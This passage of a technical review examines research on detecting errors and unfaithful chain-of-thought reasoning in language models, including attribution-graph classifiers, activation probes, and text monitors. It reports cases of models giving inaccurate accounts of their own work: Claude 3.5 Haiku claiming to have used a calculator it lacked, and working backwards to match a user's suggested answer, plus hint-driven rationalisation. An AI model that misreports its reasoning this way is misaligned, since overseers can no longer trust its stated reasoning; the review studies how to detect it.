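| Topological statistics | Share of possible edges present; reliance on a few central nodes; shortest path from an input token to the output |

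The steps came from Boolean expressions such as "not (True and False)", arithmetic with single-digit numbers, and GSM8K. Wrong steps made up 0.2%, 1.2% and 6.6% of these datasets respectively. For each measure, the table compares CRV with the best result from ten other methods.

| Dataset | AUROC, CRV | AUROC, best baseline | False positives at 95% detection, CRV | False positives, best baseline |
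|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.87% | 58.81% | 79.17% | 88.42% |
| Arithmetic | 92.47% | 76.45% | 37.09% | 63.33% |
| GSM8K | 70.17% | 62.55% | 79.61% | 86.34% |

CRV is very good at ranking arithmetic steps by how likely they are to be wrong. On the other two datasets, catching 95% of the wrong steps would mean flagging about four in five correct ones. Even on arithmetic, most steps flagged at that detection rate would be correct because errors are so rare.

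The false positive rate on the Boolean task is also unstable. If 0.2% of the 126,624 steps are wrong and a fifth are held out for testing, the test set has only about 50 wrong steps, and the cut-off depends on the two or three hardest to detect. When Zhao and colleagues trained the transcoders further on chat data, the false positive rate fell from 79.17% to 66.82%, although AUROC barely changed.

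### What does the classifier detect?

To see which statistics matter, Zhao and colleagues removed one family at a time and retrained the arithmetic classifier.

| Statistics used | AUROC | False positives at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| All three families | 92.47% | 37.09% |
| Without global statistics | 89.62% | 44.54% |
| Without node statistics | 88.31% | 49.07% |
| Without topological statistics | 90.89% | 39.19% |

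The topological statistics, which describe the graph's shape, matter least. CRV seems to depend more on which layers are active, how active they are, and how certain the model is about the next token. The graph still helps select the features that enter these statistics, but the ablation doesn't show how much that selection adds. A classifier that used the same statistics for all active features, without tracing any edges, would be a useful comparison.

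The position in the text where the graph is built also matters. At the last token of a step, the model is predicting what comes after the step. If the step ends in "7 * 14 = 98", the model predicted the 98 earlier, at the equals sign. A graph built after the 98 therefore doesn't directly trace that prediction, though it may include features from the equals sign.

Zhao and colleagues also built graphs at the last token of the previous step, before the model had written the step they were judging. AUROC was 68.66% on Boolean expressions, 85.95% on arithmetic and 70.32% on GSM8K. These graphs can reflect the difficulty of the next step or a plan that will lead to a mistake, but not the mistake itself, which the model hasn't yet made. Zhao and colleagues report a consistent advantage for the later position, but it did better in only five of the nine comparisons across their datasets and measures.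 On GSM8K, waiting for the step didn't improve AUROC, much as Afzal and colleagues found with probes on olympiad problems.

Difficulty probably explains part of the arithmetic result, too. Llama answers 95% of the expressions with three operators correctly but only 53% of those with ten. CRV still outperformed the other methods within each level of difficulty Zhao and colleagues tested, so the number of operators can't be the whole explanation. But some steps in solving an expression are harder than others, and an introductory sentence such as "we need to follow the order of operations" is almost never wrong. Comparing correct and incorrect attempts at the same step would remove these differences.

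CRV also transfers poorly. Each row of this table is a training set, and each column gives AUROC on a test set.

| Trained on | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.87% | 69.59% | 44.37% |
| Arithmetic | 61.58% | 92.47% | 57.04% |
| GSM8K | 45.77% | 55.11% | 70.17% |
| All three | 65.18% | 90.51% | 70.62% |

The arithmetic classifier performs close to chance on GSM8K, even though those problems also require arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues conclude that different kinds of reasoning fail in different ways. The classifier might instead learn which kinds of step tend to be wrong in each dataset, which would also transfer poorly. Training on all three datasets works well for arithmetic and GSM8K, but lowers performance on Boolean expressions by more than 10 points.

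### Why did the probes score near chance?

CRV learns from labelled steps, but eight of the ten methods it is compared with involve no training. The other two, a linear probe and a probe with a hidden layer, are trained, so they are the fairest comparison. Their AUROC ranged from 52.91% to 56.02%. Probes have performed much better in other studies. For example, Zhang and colleagues reported a probe AUROC of 82% on GSM8K for answers reached partway through a chain.

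In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, by contrast, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B sums of two three-digit numbers and recorded its activation at the equals sign, just before the answer. Half the answers in their data were wrong. Most of their probes predicted with over 90% accuracy whether the first digit would be right. On 685 addition steps from chains of thought on GSM8K problems, the probes' accuracy was 80–90% in the later layers. Probes trained only on the bare sums still reached over 80% on these steps.

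The type of probe made a difference. A probe that predicted the digit as a single number on a line failed, because the model arranges digits roughly in a circle. A probe with two weight vectors can recover the digit from the angle:

$$\hat{y} = \frac{10}{2\pi}\,\mathrm{atan2}(w_1\cdot x,\; w_2\cdot x).$$

Sun and colleagues trained one probe to read the digit the model was about to write and another to read the correct digit, and predicted an error when the probes gave different digits. A linear classifier can't generally make this comparison. If the possible digits are 3 and 7, the pairs (3, 3) and (7, 7) are correct and the pairs (3, 7) and (7, 3) are wrong, and no weighted sum of the two digits separates the correct pairs from the wrong ones.

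The probes in the CRV study differed from these in several ways:

| | Sun and colleagues | Probes in the CRV study |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | At the equals sign | Averaged over the whole step |
| Share of wrong examples | About half | 0.2% to 6.6% |
| What counts as wrong | A wrong digit in a sum | Any error, including a wrong choice of operation |
| Measure | Accuracy | AUROC |

Averaging doesn't seem to explain the gap, although it could dilute a signal that exists at only one token. Zhao and colleagues got slightly worse results using the last token, and Nikankin and colleagues' probes for step importance worked well on averaged activations. The different measures don't explain the gap either, since chance is 50% for both AUROC and accuracy on balanced data.

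A more likely cause is that errors are rare. This doesn't lower AUROC by itself, but it gives a probe few wrong steps to learn from. The Boolean training set has only about 200, while an activation in Llama has 4,096 entries, so a probe can easily fit accidental patterns. CRV uses several dozen numbers per step, so it is less prone to this. Some steps are also labeled wrong even though their arithmetic is right. For example, "7 * 14 = 98" is wrong if the model should have added first, and a probe that only checks the arithmetic wouldn't detect this.

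The choice of layer is another sign of trouble. Zhao and colleagues tried every layer and picked the one that did best on a small validation set. For both Boolean expressions and GSM8K, that was layer 0, which holds the token embeddings before the model has done any computation. An average of these embeddings shows little more than which tokens the step contains. Sun and colleagues found their signal mainly in later layers. Zhao and colleagues' validation set had very few wrong steps, so it may have been too noisy for picking the right layer.

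Problem difficulty should also have helped the probes predict errors, since longer expressions produce more errors and activations usually reveal something about the problem. The probes barely beat chance, which suggests that they were poor probes, not that the activations contain no information about correctness. CRV still beats the untrained methods by 8 to 17 percentage points, but its advantage over probes is probably exaggerated. Testing this would require training probes on balanced samples, using activations from the tokens where the model chooses an operation or result.

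### Labels made by machines

Zhao and colleagues labelled each Boolean and arithmetic step in two ways and kept only the steps where both labels agreed. In the first method, Llama 3.3 70B judged the step. In the second, the original model restated the remaining expression, and a program checked whether its value had changed. For example, after the step "3 + 5 = 8" in (3 + 5) * 2, the remaining expression should be 8 * 2.

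Four of the researchers also labelled about 700 steps by hand. They agreed with one another on 87.3% of steps and with the Llama judge on 84.1%. Since most steps are correct, much of this agreement would happen by chance. After correcting for chance, agreement falls to 0.42 among the researchers and 0.26 with the judge, where 1 is perfect agreement. Most disagreements were about steps that followed a mistake, so Zhao and colleagues discarded everything after the first wrong step in each chain.

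Keeping only agreed labels makes the labels cleaner but also removes many wrong steps, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. They generated 40,000 arithmetic expressions, and Llama's accuracy implies about 9,250 wrong answers, but the final dataset has only about 1,900 wrong steps. If it draws on all the expressions, roughly four in five wrong chains contribute no labelled error. The remaining errors are probably the clearest, which may make them easier to detect.

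On GSM8K, the labels come from the Llama judge alone, and they look unreliable. Llama 3.1 8B solved about 1,000 of the 1,319 test problems, which leaves about 319 wrong answers. The researchers cut each chain off at its first wrong step, so each chain can contribute at most one. But the judge labeled 6.6% of the 8,737 steps wrong, which is about 577. At least 250 of those steps must therefore come from chains with right answers. Some could be real mistakes that the model corrected later, but others are probably the judge's errors. These errors would lower every method's scores, so CRV might do better on GSM8K with accurate labels.

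### Repairing a step by silencing one feature

Zhao and colleagues also tried to use the graphs to correct mistakes. Given (7*((5+9)+7)), Llama first adds 5 and 9 to get 14. It should then add 7 to get 21 and multiply by 7 to get 147. Instead, it multiplies 7 by 14 to get 98, then adds 7 and answers 105.

CRV flagged the multiplication as wrong, and the classifier's most informative statistics pointed to an unusually high activation. The researchers traced this to feature 91814, a last-layer feature associated with multiplication. When they reran the model up to the mistake and held the feature at zero, the model wrote "Add 7 to the result: 14 + 7 = 21" and went on to reach 147.

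The experiment shows that this feature affected what the model did at that point, but it is less clear that the feature caused a fault in the model's reasoning. A last-layer feature acts almost directly on the next token, and the repaired step begins with "Add" where the original begins with "Multiply". Forbidding "Multiply" at the start of the step might have had the same effect. As with COMPASS, changing the first word may be enough to improve the reasoning that follows.

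In a second example, the model evaluates (-(5+(4*9))). It correctly reaches 41 but then subtracts it from −1, which gives −42. When the researchers amplify a multiplication feature, the model multiplies 41 by −1 and gets the right answer, −41. Here too, the change replaces the name of one operation with another.

Two successful repairs show that such corrections are possible, but they don't show how often corrections work. Zhao and colleagues chose the features by hand for problems whose answers they knew, and they don't report how many other repairs they tried. They also changed individual features, not the graph statistics that CRV uses, so the repairs don't show that an unusual graph leads to errors. A stronger test would apply one fixed rule to every flagged step, compare the results with those from silencing random features, and count how many correct steps the rule makes wrong.

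### Graphs of code and of whole answers

*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied nearly the same method to lines of code written by Gemma 2 2B. AUROC was 79.89% for Python, 68.06% for Java and 72.21% for C++, while the best baselines scored between 51% and 59%. None of those baselines was a trained probe, and the labels came from GPT-4o reading each line, not from running the code. A classifier trained on one language scored only 53–62% on another, which is barely better than chance in some cases, although the paper describes this as robust generalisation.

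In another reported example, the model wrote "high = mid" in a binary search, which can make the program loop forever. Silencing one feature changed the line to "high = mid - 1", which is correct. This is again a single chosen example, and the repair doesn't test the feature's label, "greedy matching", which is an interpretation.

*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared graphs for whole answers instead of steps. Llama 3 8B answered questions using retrieved documents, and the researchers selected 500 right and 500 wrong answers from each of three datasets. The graphs for right answers had longer paths, denser connections and less dependence on a few central nodes. A classifier trained on the graphs was on average 11.5% more accurate than asking the model whether its answer was correct. Guo and colleagues call the wrong answers "unfaithful", but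 they labeled answers only by whether another model judged them correct.

Graphs may be less useful for telling different kinds of failure apart. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined 57 failures by small Qwen models on instructions, programming and mathematics, and built detailed graphs for 23 of them. The failures did not form clearly separate groups on any single structural measure. This result is compatible with CRV, which combines many measures to compare wrong steps with right ones, but it lowers the chance that a simple property of the graph will explain what went wrong.

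A graph's accuracy also depends on the transcoders. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt with cross-layer transcoders, compared with 37% with the per-layer type that CRV uses. The rest came from error terms, which have no inputs in the graph and can't be interpreted. CRV's statistics include the influence of these terms, so it may partly detect text on which the transcoders are inaccurate.

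The method also takes a lot of computation. Zhao and colleagues trained their transcoders on 32 H200 processors. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training cross-layer transcoders on a single H100 takes about 210 hours for a model with 2 billion parameters and 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion. Training happens only once per model, but CRV also needs a new graph for every step. Zhao and colleagues say it needs orders of magnitude more computation than the other methods they tested, and they present it as a research tool, not a practical detector.

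## Has the model already decided before it writes its steps?

The classifiers built on attribution graphs predict whether a step is correct, not whether the model used it. Researchers look for unused steps by checking when the final answer can be read from the model's activations, and how much a reader could tell about it from the text at that point. If the answer can be read from the activations much earlier than from the text, the model may be writing out a search for an answer it already has.

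### Three ways to predict the coming answer

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, ran this test on two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and GPT-OSS 120B. Their questions came from MMLU-Redux, which covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, and from the much harder GPQA-Diamond. Every question has four options, and each paragraph of the chain counts as a step. At each point they predicted the option the model would finally choose, right or wrong, in three ways:

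- An attention probe read the activations of all the tokens so far.
- For a forced answer, they cut the chain off, made the model answer at once, and recorded its probabilities for the four letters.
- A text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the chain so far and named the option the model seemed to favour. Its instructions were not to solve the question itself and to reply "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign.

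In its simplest form, an attention probe computes

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{u\cdot h_j}}{\sum_{m\le t} e^{u\cdot h_m}}, \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(W\sum_{j\le t}\alpha_j h_j + b\Big),$$

where $h_j$ is the activation at token $j$ in one layer, $t$ is the latest token and $p$ holds the probabilities of the four options. Training sets $u$, $W$ and $b$. If the only sign of the answer is at a token 200 places back, the probe can give that token most of the weight.

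A linear probe on the latest token alone predicted R1's final answer 31.9% of the time, averaged over all positions in its MMLU-Redux chains. That is little better than chance, and the attention probe reached 88.0%. The model doesn't have to represent its final answer at every token, so a probe that sees only one token usually misses it. The 88.0% includes the end of the chain, where the text often gives the answer, so it doesn't measure early prediction.

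### How far does the text lag behind?

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were already accurate at the start of the chain, and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three were much less accurate at the start and improved together. Boppana and colleagues call a chain performative when the model keeps writing without revealing an answer it is already confident of.

To compare datasets, the researchers plotted each method's accuracy against the share of the chain written so far and smoothed the results by fitting a quadratic curve. They then calculated the difference between the slopes of two curves in each 5% of the chain and averaged these differences.

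| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answers against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 80% to 95% over a chain while the monitor's rises from 40% to 95%. The average slopes are 0.15 and 0.55, so the performativity is 0.40, the same as the starting gap. If the probe instead stayed 20 points ahead of the monitor throughout, the slopes would be equal and the performativity would be zero. R1's performativity of 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond therefore means that the text and the activations gained information at nearly the same rate, but there may still have been a gap between the probe and the monitor.

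The monitor's instructions also widen the gap, because they forbid it from working out the answer itself. Someone who knows the subject could predict R1's answer to an easy question that way, without reading any of the chain. The measure therefore shows how late the text reveals a preference, not how much the activations add to what an informed reader could guess.

Smaller models had smaller gaps, mainly in the first half of the chain. The probe's average accuracy on MMLU-Redux was 55% for a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters and 73% for one with 32 billion. A small model can answer fewer questions outright, so it has to work out more of them in writing. The comparison is rough because many of the probes for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models seem to have trained badly.

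Boppana and colleagues then asked whether moments of apparent doubt are also performative. In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux chains from R1, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more from start to finish. Backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realisations made up 2.0% of the steps in these chains and 4.5% in the others. The figures for GPT-OSS were 5.3% and 9.6%. The researchers write in their abstract that such moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction, but these rates support a weaker claim, that the moments are about half as common when the probe is confident throughout.

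When R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant, it wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, while the probe's confidence in one option stayed above 90%. On a question about printing part of a tuple in Python 3, the probe first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2. Its prediction changed at about the time the text mentioned the difference between the versions, at step 38. Across many chains, doubt in the text sometimes followed a shift in the probe's output and sometimes preceded it, depending on the model, the dataset and the number of steps in the comparison.

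The probe could also end chains early. According to the abstract, this saved up to 80% of tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy. In the settings that the paper describes in detail, R1 kept 97% of its accuracy on both datasets while using 68% fewer tokens on MMLU-Redux and 50% fewer on GPQA-Diamond. On recall questions, a fairer baseline would be the same model answering without a chain.

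### Comparing text and activations at every step

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for the same mismatch in nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on seven sets of problems. At the end of each step, they used the logit lens to read the probability $p_t$ of the correct answer. They also checked whether that answer had appeared anywhere in the text so far. Their measure is the share of the $T$ steps on which the two agree:

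$$\mathrm{BCA} = \frac{1}{T}\,\big|\{t : (p_t > 0.3) \Leftrightarrow (\text{the answer has appeared by step } t)\}\big| .$$

If the lens passes 0.3 at step 3 of a ten-step chain and the text gives the answer at step 8, they disagree on steps 3 to 7, and the agreement is 50%. The average was 61.9%, with a range from 4% to 92% depending mostly on the problems. Li and colleagues sorted 168,302 mismatches into five types:

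| Type | What happens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulated step | The text continues while the lens reading barely changes | 58.0% |
| Hidden reasoning | The reading jumps with no matching change in the text | 19.9% |
| Contradictory state | The lens and the text disagree with high confidence | 15.5% |
| Silent error correction | They disagree for a while, then agree again | 5.2% |
| Premature convergence | The lens settles on the answer at least two steps before the text | 1.4% |

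The types overlap. In one large sample, 68% of the mismatched steps met the criteria for more than one.

Li and colleagues take the confabulated steps as evidence that models usually settle on an answer and then keep writing plausible reasoning. But their measure also records a mismatch whenever the answer is in the text and the lens reading is low, even if the model hasn't decided early. This could easily happen because at the end of a sentence the model is predicting the start of the next one. The text may also mention the correct option while listing the choices. Of the confabulated steps, 85% occurred without premature convergence, which is hard to reconcile with an early decision.

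Across 35 combinations of model and task, agreement tended to be lower where writing out steps raised accuracy more (a correlation of −0.42, largely due to one planning task). If a model gets many more answers right with steps than without them, it usually can't have had the right answer before it started writing them.

Their interventions are more informative. Replacing the text of steps classed only as confabulated changed accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more, so the confabulated steps seem to matter less. Cutting the chain at a confabulated step also gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random step, but this may be because confabulated steps tend to come later, which would leave more of the reasoning in place.

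In another test, Li and colleagues removed the answer's direction from the activations at one strength and reversed it at three others. At the most effective strength, this changed whether DeepSeek's distilled 32B model was right on 11 of 20 planning problems (55%). But pushing a model away from its answer in the late layers would probably change the output no matter when it had decided.

### Can a probe tell that a hint will win?

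A model may also write its steps to justify an answer that came from a hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, tried to detect this from activations in Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B. Like Young, they compared each model's answers with and without a hint, but they hinted at each answer option in turn. The hint was an expert's opinion, a tag containing the supposed answer, or an answer the model appeared to have already given.

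They labelled the reasoning motivated if the model switched to the hinted option, aligned if it chose that option with or without the hint, and resistant if it kept a different answer. For the expert and tag hints, they left out chains containing the words "hint", "expert" or "metadata", so that the probes used only chains that apparently didn't mention the hint.

Before the model had written anything, their probes distinguished motivated cases from the other two types with an average AUROC of 65% to 82%. On the narrower task of telling motivated from aligned cases, these early probes did about as well as GPT-5-nano after it had read the whole chain. Probes at the end of the chain did better than GPT-5-nano, though only slightly for Llama. As in Nikankin and colleagues' comparison with Gemini, only the probes had labelled examples to learn from. GPT-5-nano is also a small model, so a stronger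 monitor might match the probes.

An AUROC of 65% to 82% before the model writes its steps shows that whether a hint will sway the model is partly predictable, but it doesn't show that the model has already decided. A model that is unsure of its answer is presumably easier to sway, and a probe could detect that uncertainty. The probe could also compare the hint with the option the model would otherwise favour. A classifier that reads only the question and the hint would show how much of the signal comes from such cues, but Mirtaheri and Belkin don't report one.

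They also trained probes to identify which option the hint had named. For Qwen on MMLU with an expert's hint, probe accuracy in one middle layer was 99% at the start of the chain, fell to nearly 25% (chance) in the middle and rose to 95% at the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. Later tokens can still attend to the hint in the prompt, so the drop in accuracy doesn't mean the model has lost it. At the end, probes could often identify the hinted option even when the model had chosen another, so they weren't simply detecting the final answer.

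### Corrupting a step

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested steps by making them wrong. They changed one step, for example from "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32", deleted everything after it and asked for the answer. If $m$ is the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit of any other token, their measure, normalized logit difference decay, is

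$$\mathrm{NLDD} = 100 \times \frac{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupt}}}{|m_{\text{clean}}|} .$$

If the margin falls from 8 to 2, the NLDD is 75. A negative value means that the corruption made the model more confident in the correct answer. (Ye and colleagues first divide each margin by a constant for each model so that they can compare models, but the constant cancels out of the ratio.)

On grade-school mathematics, NLDD averaged about 96 for Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and 61 for Gemma 2 9B, so the answers depended heavily on the chain. On PrOntoQA, a set of true-or-false logic puzzles, Gemma was right 99% of the time with an NLDD of −52. Ye and colleagues conclude that it already had the answer and that the steps interfered. The wording of the corrupted steps could also contribute to the negative score. Statements such as "Every wumpus is a zumpus" become "No wumpus is a zumpus",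 and the "No" might push the model towards "False" whether or not the model follows the logic.

Ye and colleagues call the step with the highest average NLDD the reasoning horizon. They place it 70–85% of the way through the chain and say that later steps have little or even harmful influence. Their table of horizons gives a wider range:

| Task | Steps | Llama | DeepSeek-Coder | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
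| Grade-school mathematics | 8 | 6 (75%) | 5 (63%) | 6 (75%) |
| Matching brackets | 12 | 11 (92%) | 11 (92%) | 9 (75%) |
| PrOntoQA | 16 | 16 (100%) | 16 (100%) | 11 (69%) |

For two of the models on PrOntoQA, the peak is at the last step, so there are no later steps that could lose influence. For Llama on brackets, the average NLDD is at most 3, and the peak may be noise.

Deleting the rest of the chain also makes NLDD hard to interpret. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a low value late in the chain can mean that the earlier steps were already enough to give the answer. In the pen problem, a third step that repeats "so 31 pens work" would have little influence even if the model had needed both earlier steps. The horizon is therefore compatible with a model that works out the answer in its written steps and reaches it shortly before the text ends.

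Tests on finished chains may also miss what the steps did while the model was writing them. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that models reading a completed chain tend to take the answer from its text rather than follow the steps again. In the same study, models that were stopped after writing the first step gave the correct answer in fewer than 5% of the trials that eventually succeeded.

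### Does an early answer make the steps unnecessary?

An answer that a probe can read early might have several sources, and each calls for a different control.

| Possible source of the early answer | Control |
|---|---|
| The probe works it out | Ask the model for its own answer at the same point |
| The text is about to mention that option | Train a second probe to predict the next option mentioned |
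| The question is easy | Use questions that the model can't answer without steps |
| The model has a first guess, which later steps check | Change the steps and see whether the answer changes |

An attention probe sees the whole question, so in principle it could learn to solve some questions itself. To rule this out, Boppana and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on random labels and found that it did no better than chance. But no probe could predict random labels for new questions, even one that could solve them, so this control doesn't answer the objection. Their forced-answer results answer it for R1. When the probe and R1's forced answer disagreed at the start of an MMLU-Redux chain, the forced answer was right more often, so R1 could already give these answers itself. In the smallest distilled models, the probe did much better than forced answers, so there it may have solved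 some questions itself.

Information can also be readable in a model's activations before the model can use it to answer. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), linear probes could read the carries of a calculation from the model's activations on the prompt. But when the researchers asked the model for its answer at successive points in the chain of thought, the answer usually became consistently correct only near the end.

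In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested whether probes detect the option about to be written instead of the final answer. They gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and examined the token just before a wrong candidate first appeared in its reasoning. At that token, one probe predicted the next candidate 96.6% of the time (chance was 23.4%), while another predicted the final answer only 22.1% of the time (chance was 18.6%). A probe that predicts the answer just before it appears in the text may therefore be detecting only the next word.

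This doesn't seem to explain the results on MMLU. Han and colleagues used an attention probe over the whole text with Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions, and its accuracy was 63 percentage points above the baseline for the final answer but only 23 points above for the next option. Even before the chain had mentioned any option letter, the probe for the final answer was 40 points above the baseline. On 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12% of the time, so the probe wasn't just solving the questions. The two experiments differ in task, model, probe and position, and Han and colleagues couldn't determine which difference reversed the result.

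Whether the model has already decided depends heavily on the difficulty of the question. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) used problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", for which nine models wrote out B = 5 and then A = 6. The best linear probe could read the value of A only 18–26% of the time before the chain of thought, depending on the model, compared with 93–100% during it. On their own, these results might miss an answer spread over several tokens, since single-token linear probes also failed in *Reasoning Theater*.

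Kudo and colleagues replaced activations with those from a different problem. Once the chain was complete, replacing activations in the chain could change the final answer, but replacing those in the question could not, so the model was evidently using what it had written. Replacing activations anywhere can disrupt a model's processing, so *Bypassing the Rationale* compares the effect of changing activations at reasoning tokens with that of matching changes elsewhere.

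To tell whether an early answer is only a first guess, researchers need to follow the answer through the chain. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) made three reasoning models give an answer after every sentence of their reasoning. They left out questions that a model could answer correctly without steps. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. It came 13–23% of the way through the chain for a Gemma 4 model and 43–68% for GPT-OSS 20B. In many chains, the model gave a different answer with high confidence before the boundary and later dropped it, so an early, confident answer doesn't always mean that the model has decided.

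They then changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS's chains on AIME problems, each by no more than 5. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary and removed the rest of the chain, the model kept its answer 61% of the time. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary and left the whole chain in place, it kept its answer 95% of the time. The early steps matter more, although the comparison is biased towards this result because only the second version leaves a correct derivation in place. When they changed half of the later numbers, the model changed its answer 28% of the time, so it doesn't ignore what comes after the boundary.

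Scalena and colleagues call these later steps epiphenomenal, meaning that they accompany the answer without affecting it. But a check can be useful even if it rarely changes the answer. If rechecking corrects one answer in 20, it will look useless in the other 19 chains, and in the corrected chain the boundary will fall later. Stopping every chain early is a better test of what the checks contribute. When Scalena and colleagues used an attention probe to stop chains on competition problems as soon as it detected a final answer, the model kept 89% of its accuracy and wrote 39% fewer tokens. When they waited until the probe had detected a final answer for five sentences in a row, the model kept 98% of its accuracy and wrote 26% fewer tokens. Some of the accuracy lost by stopping early comes from the probe stopping chains before the boundary, so this test doesn't isolate the value of rechecking.

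## Can a mismatch between text and computation be detected in a single answer?

The tests for unused steps mostly compare many chains, or change a chain and run the model again. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used attribution graphs to investigate, for each of three answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, whether the written reasoning matched the computation that produced the answer.

### Three calculations by Claude 3.5 Haiku

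In the first answer, the model had to find the square root of 0.64. The graph showed that it did this by computing the square root of 64, so it did the calculation its text described.

In the second case, the model needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. The researchers found no sign of a calculation in the graph and concluded that the model was guessing.

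The third answer needed the same cosine, but this time the user said they had worked out the problem by hand and got 4. The model gave the cosine, which it would next multiply by 5, as 0.8. (In radians, the true value is about 0.755.) The graph traced the 0.8 to the user's 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5. The model had worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to get a cosine that would lead to the user's answer. When the researchers inhibited the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, the model moved away from 0.8.

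They also changed the user's suggested answer. In the cosine problem, the chain of thought always ended at the suggested answer. In the square root problem, the model always found that the square root of 64 is 8, though it sometimes expressed doubt about this result.

These cases show that a graph can sometimes reveal where a written number came from. They don't show how often, because the researchers chose examples where the method worked and had a good idea of what they would find. The evidence for guessing is weaker than the evidence for working backwards, because a graph leaves out part of the computation. The model may have used something the graph missed, such as the fact that the cosine of an arbitrary large number is most often near 1 or −1. Because the method holds attention fixed, it can't explain why the model attended to the user's answer.

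One of the most convincing tests is to change the answer the user suggests. This doesn't require access to the model's internals, but someone must first suspect that the hint influenced the model. The researchers suggested looking for signs of unfaithfulness that hold across many prompts and that an automatic detector could use.

### CIE-Scorer

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, introduced such a detector in May. They tested it on a set of chains that experts had labelled faithful or unfaithful, from Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*. The detector, CIE-Scorer, represents each chain as two graphs, one "internal" and one "external", and measures the distance between them. It treats each sentence as a step:

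1. In each sentence, it discards the tokens that the model was most certain about. It replaces each remaining token with an alternative and lets the model finish the sentence. It keeps the few tokens whose replacement most changes the sentence's meaning and the model's next predictions.
2. It builds an attribution graph at the last of these tokens, tracing back only to the other tokens it kept. A trained network turns this graph into the sentence's internal vector.
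3. It averages the model's layer-15 activations over the sentence. A second trained network turns the average into the external vector.
4. It links each sentence to the next one, and to all later ones in proportion to how similar their vectors are. It does this once with the internal vectors and once with the external ones.

Let $x_i$ be the external vectors and $A_{ij}$ the links between them, and let $y_k$ and $B_{kl}$ be the internal vectors and links. The distance is

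$$s = \min_{\pi} \sum_{i,j,k,l} \Big[\alpha\,(A_{ij}-B_{kl})^2 + (1-\alpha)\,\lVert x_i - y_k\rVert^2\Big]\,\pi_{ik}\,\pi_{jl} .$$

The number $\pi_{ik}$ is how strongly sentence $i$ in one graph is matched to sentence $k$ in the other, and the formula uses the matching that makes the total smallest. The constant $\alpha$, which is 0.4 or 0.5, sets the relative weight of differences in the links and differences in the vectors. If $s$ exceeds a threshold, CIE-Scorer classifies the chain as unfaithful.

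The distance compares two internal signals, because the external graph also comes from the model's activations. It is therefore not quite a direct measurement of the mismatch between text and computation. It also depends on the experts' labels. Training minimises $s$ for chains labelled faithful and $\max(0, m-s)$ for the others, which pushes their distance up to at least $m$. The two networks can learn to do this from any difference between the two groups, even one unrelated to faithfulness.

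Without the network that encodes the attribution graphs, accuracy fell by 7 to 13 percentage points. That suggests the encoding helps, but training a classifier on only the layer-15 averages would better test whether the graphs add anything.

The table gives F1 scores for chains written by Llama 3.1 8B. Shen, Tan and colleagues compare CIE-Scorer with one language-model judge. Its scores are the same as those of the benchmark's step judge, which checks individual steps for errors. They leave out the benchmark's other judge, which assesses the faithfulness of the whole chain.

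| Questions | CIE-Scorer | Step judge | Whole-chain judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic (LogiQA) | 60.8 | 59.4 | 77.7 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 71.5 | 67.3 | 69.7 |
| Algebra (AQuA) | 72.8 | 70.3 | 67.8 |
| Biomedicine (HLE-Bio) | 79.7 | 69.2 | 79.2 |

CIE-Scorer beats the step judge on all four sets, but it is far behind the whole-chain judge on logic and level with it on biomedicine. The whole-chain judge is also more accurate on logic (73.6% against 69.0%) and algebra (82.0% against 77.0%). The comparison is approximate, since CIE-Scorer is trained on some of the chains and the test sets may differ. There are only about 40 biomedical chains per model, so one or two could change how the methods rank on that set.

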